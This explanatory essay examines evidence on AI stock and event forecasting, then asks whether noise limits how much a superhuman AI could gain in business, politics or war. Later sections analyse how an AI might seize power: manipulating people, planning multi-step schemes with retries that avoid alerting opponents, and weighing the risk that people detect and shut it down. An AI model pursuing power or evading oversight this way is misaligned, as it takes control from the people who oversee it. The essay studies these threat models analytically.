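Most evidence that AI can beat the stock market comes from backtests, which apply a trading rule to past data. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan of Stanford and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict share returns from public data, then used it to revise the portfolios of American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. The funds' managers earned excess returns of about $2.8 million per fund each quarter, and the revised portfolios earned about $17 million more than that. The model beat 93% of the managers.

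If these figures are right, public information contained far more than fund managers extracted from it. But the managers of 1990 lacked the algorithms and computers to extract the rest, so the model's success does not show that they made poor use of the tools they had. The paper therefore treats the gap as a measure of the cost of processing public information, much like the cost of research in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

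The funds also could not all have made this money at the same time. If a thousand of them had each gained $17 million a quarter, other investors would have had to lose about $68 billion a year. The funds' trades would have moved prices long before their gains reached that total, and deHaan has said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang examined how an advantage of this kind changes over time. They asked language models whether a headline was good or bad news for a company's shares, then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The strategy worked best for small companies and bad news. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the yearly return above that of safe government debt divided by the standard deviation of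 that excess return, fell steeply as use of the models spread.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, before trading costs |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.5 |
| 2022 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.2 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret the drop as a sign that traders had begun to use language models and made prices more efficient. That probably explains only part of it. ChatGPT became public at the end of November 2022, so its spread can hardly account for the drop between 2021 and 2022. The estimates for the shortest periods are also very noisy, with standard errors of about 2 for the first and 1.5 for the last. Trading costs matter too, because the portfolio changes every day. If buying and selling together cost 0.2% of its value a day, the total would be about 50% a year.

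### Leakage

A backtest of a language model has a further problem, called leakage. The model's training data may include reports of the crash in share prices in March 2020. If a researcher gives it headlines from February 2020 and asks what to sell, its answer may be based on those reports instead of a prediction from the headlines. The backtest then shows a large profit that nobody could have made at the time.

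Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall past values of stock indices and economic statistics even when told to use only earlier information. Hiding company names and dates did not fully help, because the models could often work them out from context. Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of headlines avoids the problem by starting in October 2021, just after the training data of the first models they tested ended.

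That solution leaves only a short test period for any new model, and it does not stop developers from tuning a system to old questions. Forecasting start-ups run their bots on snapshots of past data as often as they like and keep the changes that improve the score. Some of those changes will have helped only by luck, so the bot is likely to do worse on new questions than it did in the backtest.

### Live trading trials

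In a live trial, models cannot have learned the outcomes in training, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. In the best-known one, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money. After about 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had lost between 31% and 63%.

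The contest was far too short to rank the models. If a trader holds positions worth ten times their capital and prices typically move 2.5% a day, the capital rises or falls by about 25% on a typical day, so luck could easily explain even a 22% gain over the whole contest. Even Medallion would have had only a 67% chance of being ahead after 17 days. The heavy losses do show that most of the models took reckless risks, which is a weakness however good their predictions were.

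Academic trials have run for longer, but are still too short to separate skill from luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on American shares and Polymarket contracts. Models that people rate highly in conversation were not consistently better traders. Over 50 trading days, even a fund as good as Medallion could expect a t-statistic of only about 0.9, below the usual threshold of 2. With 21 models, one or two would be likely to look excellent by luck.

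AI-run funds have longer records, though the older ones used much weaker systems. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which began in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson to choose shares, was well behind the S&P 500 after five years. One founder told Alexander that his company, which uses a newer system, was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believed him but acknowledged that the result could be luck, and no audited record is public.

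The companies with the best systems may have little reason to publish them. A founder of the start-up Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and Mantic, another start-up, says some of its customers already use its forecasts for trading decisions. The Preseen founder expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, which would leave ordinary bettors without an edge and force the AIs to make their money from one another.

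## Whether noise limits what a superhuman AI could gain

The trading trials were too short to show what a far better predictor could earn. Several writers have approached the question by argument instead, and they have in mind much broader contests, such as business, politics and war. The case that a superhuman AI would gain little has three steps:

1. Contests for wealth and power resemble poker and markets more than chess.
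2. In such contests, noise limits how often the better player wins.
3. An AI far more intelligent than people would therefore have only a modest advantage over them.

Grace (2022) touches on all three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, although she guesses that AI has a lot of headroom above human performance. She expects little headroom in chaotic systems such as the weather, which AI probably can't predict much further ahead than people can. She also argues that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage, because money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty bring power too, and an AI may lack them.

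Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, defend the second step. They define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still obeys the laws of physics, and argue that chaos limits even this mind. They accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room to outperform people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to accepting the first and third steps. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan says that most tasks aren't like chess, and lists computational limits, intrinsic limits and missing knowledge as obstacles to better performance.

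### Which contests resemble poker

The first step is partly true, since elections, price wars and battles combine chance with hidden information and opponents who respond to each other's moves. But poker and sport are unusually uncertain because predictable contests would lose their audience or their players. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines "heightball", in which the athletes line up and the tallest wins, and points out that nobody would watch it. In poker, weak players who never won would stop playing. No organiser keeps wars or industries close in this way. A company that can make batteries at half its rivals' cost, for example, can undercut them on every sale.

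Much of what brings wealth and power also depends little on predicting uncertain events. Grace expects a lot of room for improvement where people think slowly or use awkward methods, such as calculating with only a few digits in mind at once. Computational limits often matter less than they seem to, because an approximate answer is enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

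Some obstacles have nothing to do with noise or computation. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A clinical trial, for example, takes years however clever its designer is. Such limits could slow an AI's gains a great deal.

### The pinball calculation

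In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how chaos limits prediction in a simplified pinball machine. The machine has three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces off each disc at the angle at which it arrives. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

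Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance *b* to one side of a disc's centre line. It strikes the disc at an angle θ from head-on, where *b* = *R* sin θ. If the aim is off by a small amount d*b*, the angle changes by

dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ)

which is at least d*b*/*R*, because cos θ is never more than 1. The bounce turns the ball by twice this extra angle, and the ball then travels at least *L* before it reaches another disc. By that time it is off course by at least

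2*L* × dθ ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × d*b* = 5 × d*b*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. The table starts from an error the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disc might miss it completely. Atomic precision therefore allows useful forecasts for fewer than 12 bounces.

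Even large gains in precision add few predictable bounces here. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, would let the player predict fewer than nine more bounces.

Heninger uses quantum mechanics to justify the atomic limit, but this argument is doubtful, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle has very little effect on an object as heavy as a pinball and by itself would allow much finer precision. But heat makes the atoms in the ball and the discs vibrate, so the practical limit may still be close to his. The exact limit hardly affects the conclusion, because even ten million times more precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

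### Avoiding chaos or controlling it

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, the small bats at the bottom of the board, and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them. They keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. The limit on predicting the ball is therefore a poor guide to how many points a player can score.

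An AI could likewise choose contests in which its skill matters. A poker professional looks for a table of weak players, and an investor can ignore every share whose price seems about right. An AI could also gather more information, since noise that is irreducible with the information available may be reducible with more. A campaign that pays for a private poll can predict an election better than one that only reads the newspapers.

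Influencing an outcome can also replace predicting it. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after each bounce would have to predict only one bounce at a time, and an error of 0.1 mm grows to about 0.5 mm in one bounce. An investor who can't predict whether a company's managers will improve can sometimes buy the company and replace them.

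People may be harder to control than pinballs. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. But an AI could adjust its actions to how the person reacts. It could also address a million people and rely on a certain share of them to respond. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable even when the details aren't, but in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

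### Small edges that add up

The second step concerns how often the better player wins a single contest, which matters less when contests repeat. Under the square-root law, an edge outgrows the noise over enough independent trials. The Medallion fund, for example, made a fortune while reportedly being right on only 50.75% of its trades.

Branwen gives an example from chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had an Elo rating of about 3358, while the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player ever, was about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

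1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

If an AI won 94% of single games, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The formula counts a draw as half a win, so some of the other 6% would be draws. The same arithmetic applies to noisier games such as poker, but the better player needs far more trials to win as reliably.

Small advantages can also decide who gets the reward. Branwen points out that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company's profit is 3% of revenue and better planning cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by about half. The company can spend the extra profit on growth, which may increase its advantage further.

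Such gains don't always compound. Renaissance had to take most of Medallion's profits out because the fund's strategy could use only a limited amount of money. If the shipping company's rivals copy its planning, competition will lower prices until most of the benefit goes to customers.

### How near people are to the limits

The third step requires both that limits exist and that the best people are already close to them. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that the limits to prediction are real but finds no reason to think that people are particularly near them.

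Sotala's best evidence is that superforecasters could see much further ahead than other participants in the same tournaments. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so he thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did. Their judgement gained them months of foresight without enormously more effort.

Gains in weather forecasting have been much smaller. Heninger and Johnson say that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that exponentially growing computing power has been offsetting a problem that becomes exponentially harder with each extra day forecast. World events may become equally hard to predict at some point, but the superforecasters' results show that most people had not reached that point.

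How far an AI could surpass the superforecasters is less certain. Sotala cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Extra variables help only if there is enough data to estimate their effects, and a political crisis may have few useful precedents.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have already contradicted their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The Metaculus results don't yet settle the dispute over forecasting, because the best bots have not clearly outperformed professional forecasters.

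Grace offers a different reason to doubt that intelligence brings great power. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average. Branwen replies that intelligence makes little difference to any one decision, but its benefits add up over a lifetime as luck cancels out. Both arguments rely on differences between people, which are weak evidence about an AI more intelligent than any person.

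Grace also compares an AI with a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. One AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably not have cut that to an afternoon. But Branwen notes that developers can copy software onto as many computers as they have, so the relevant comparison may be with thousands or millions of such AIs.

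### Single attempts, ruin and rivals

These replies work best for an AI that can make many separate attempts. A coup or a decisive battle may happen only once. A plan that needs ten steps to succeed, each with an independent 90% chance, works only about 35% of the time. Grace suggests that an AI might manage schemes slightly more complicated than today's, but that uncertainty about the world could defeat anything much more ambitious.

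If the AI can retry a failed step once, and the two tries are independent, its chance of completing each step rises to 99% and its chance of completing all ten rises to 90%. Noise therefore lowers the chance of success far more for a fixed plan than for one that allows retries. A retry is possible only if the first failure neither alerts opponents nor uses up something the AI can't replace.

A single failure can also end the AI's attempts to gain power. If people have a 5% chance of discovering its plan and shutting it down on each attempt, they have a 64% chance of doing so within 20 attempts. Like a bettor who stakes too much, the AI could have an edge on every attempt and still face ruin. It could reduce the danger by taking smaller risks, but it would then gain power more slowly, giving people more time to respond.

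Copies of an AI don't necessarily provide many independent attempts. If a thousand copies share a mistaken belief, they may all fail together, just as correlated bets tend to lose together. Giving the copies different information or training would help, but developers might struggle to find which mistakes they share.

A superhuman AI may also gain little if its rivals improve as well. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, so that trials turn out much as before. She adds that an AI's advantage depends on what tools people have. An AI artist would easily outpace someone making pictures in 2015, but might have almost no lead over someone using the image generators available by the end of 2022. If people always have tools nearly as capable as the most advanced AI, its lead over them may stay small.

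Adaptation protects people only if they can keep up. Two companies with equally good AI systems might gain no advantage over each other while both drive every company without such a system out of business. In a zero-sum contest, an AI can win at most what everyone else can lose. In a market that is already close to efficient, this may be only a small excess return, but in a contest for political power it could be nearly all of that power.

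### What an unbeatable market shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, draw the opposite lesson from markets. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they use the stock market as an example of something that predicts better than nearly every individual. They imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes the game *Super Mario Bros.* The sellers have heard of the game too, so the price already reflects its popularity. They think the uncle's position shows what it is like to face a superior intelligence.

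They call the general idea relative efficiency. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob in some field if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which her estimates are wrong. Her estimates may still be far from perfect. For a numerical estimate, this implies that

average of (true value − Alice's estimate), given everything Bob knows = 0

In their example, extremely advanced aliens visit and estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be wrong, but people cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. If anyone on Earth could think of a reason the estimate was 10% too low, the aliens would have thought of it too.

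Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if he can't predict any of the ways she fails to achieve her goals. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most chess players, because when he makes a move that looks bad to them, they should doubt their own judgement. He isn't efficient relative to Stockfish, a leading chess program, which can find his mistakes. Efficiency requires a large gap in skill, since a player only moderately better than Bob will still make some blunders that Bob can recognise.

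The uncle's failure to beat the market could be due to noise or to the strength of the other traders. In a market that takes bets on a fair coin, noise prevents anyone from earning an excess return, even if the traders know nothing special. A market that takes bets on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even has no noise, but nobody can earn an excess return there either if every trader has already calculated the digit.

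The difficulty of beating a market is therefore not evidence of noise by itself. A better test is whether a trader with better methods can profit where others fail. Medallion's record suggests that one can in the stock market, so at least part of the difficulty must come from competing with other traders. A superhuman AI might find those traders much easier to beat, but it would face the same irreducible noise as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat markets as unbeatable either. They mention friends who made money by predicting how share prices would react to the COVID lockdowns.

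The comparison with markets also understates how bad it could be to face a superior opponent. An investor who can't outpredict the market can still earn roughly the market's return by buying an index fund, whereas a novice who can't outplay Carlsen loses the game. Noise also protects the investor, because shares chosen at random will often beat the index, while random chess moves would practically never beat Carlsen. The danger comes from an opponent who can use better prediction to pursue goals that conflict with other people's, since better prediction alone need not harm anyone.

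### Where more intelligence pays

Computational mechanics, a field that studies how much the past of a process reveals about its future, gives a more exact way to compare contests. Let *X* be the information available to a forecaster and *Y* the outcome. Three quantities then matter:

- The irreducible uncertainty, *H*(*Y*|*X*), is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that remain after the best possible use of *X*.
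- The reducible uncertainty, *E* = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), is the average number of bits that *X* reveals about the outcome. It is the mutual information that limits the growth of a Kelly bettor's capital at fair odds.
- The complexity of the predictor, *C*, is the number of bits a perfect forecaster has to extract from *X*. To calculate it, one groups together all observations that lead to the same forecast and takes the entropy of the groups.

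The ratio *E*/*C*, which can't exceed 1, is the amount of foresight gained per bit of complexity. Suppose someone fills an urn with 100 balls, tossing a coin to decide whether each is black or white, and then draws one at random. A perfect forecaster has to know how many balls are black, which takes about 4.4 bits on average. That knowledge provides only about 0.007 bits of information on the colour of the ball drawn, so *E*/*C* is less than 0.002.

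More intelligence improves forecasts most when *E* is large but the available information is too complex for people to use. If *E* is small, even a perfect forecast is little better than a guess. If *E* is large and *C* is small, people can probably make good forecasts already.

The framework leaves out some things that matter in a contest. *C* doesn't measure how hard it is to discover the right rule. If a lamp lights whenever an odd number of 1,000 switches are on, a forecaster needs only one bit, whether the number is odd or even, but discovering that rule may take a long time. A competitor's profit also depends on how much of *E* its rivals already use, how much money is at stake and how many bets it can make.

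Whether a share will rise or fall tomorrow is uncertain by about 1 bit. Medallion's reported win rate corresponds to only 0.00016 bits of information per trade. Better methods might reveal more, but *E* is probably still small, while *C* may be large because many weak signals each carry a little information. More intelligence would therefore add little to any one forecast, but it could still be very profitable across millions of trades, until they used up the strategy's capacity.

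In poker, the betting can reveal much more. A hold'em player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, or about 10.3 bits of uncertainty. If the opponent's bets narrow these to 100 equally likely hands, about 6.6 bits remain, so the bets have revealed about 3.6 bits. *C* is also high, because the meaning of a bet depends on the cards and on all the opponent's earlier actions. More intelligence should help a lot against opponents whose bets reveal more than other players notice. It helps less against someone who bets the same way with strong and weak hands, and it can't reduce the uncertainty about the next card.

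One question in the superforecasters' tournament was whether Russian forces would enter Kharkiv, in Ukraine, by 10 May 2014. Some of the uncertainty may have been irreducible, because the outcome could depend on decisions leaders had not yet made. Forecasters could reduce the rest by judging how evidence such as troop movements and past crises fitted together. Sotala repeats an unconfirmed press claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. If that is true, better judgement helped more than better information, and greater intelligence might improve such forecasts further.

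AI systems' success on forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that they can do this. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's questions about real-world events include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can answer these questions, but there may be little data on a new political crisis.

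A government can also use a forecast to change the outcome, for example by reinforcing a city that it expects an enemy to attack. If this raises the chance of preventing a war from 60% to 80%, it halves the risk. But there would still be a 20% chance of war, and if war broke out, the government couldn't rely on later trials to make up for the loss.
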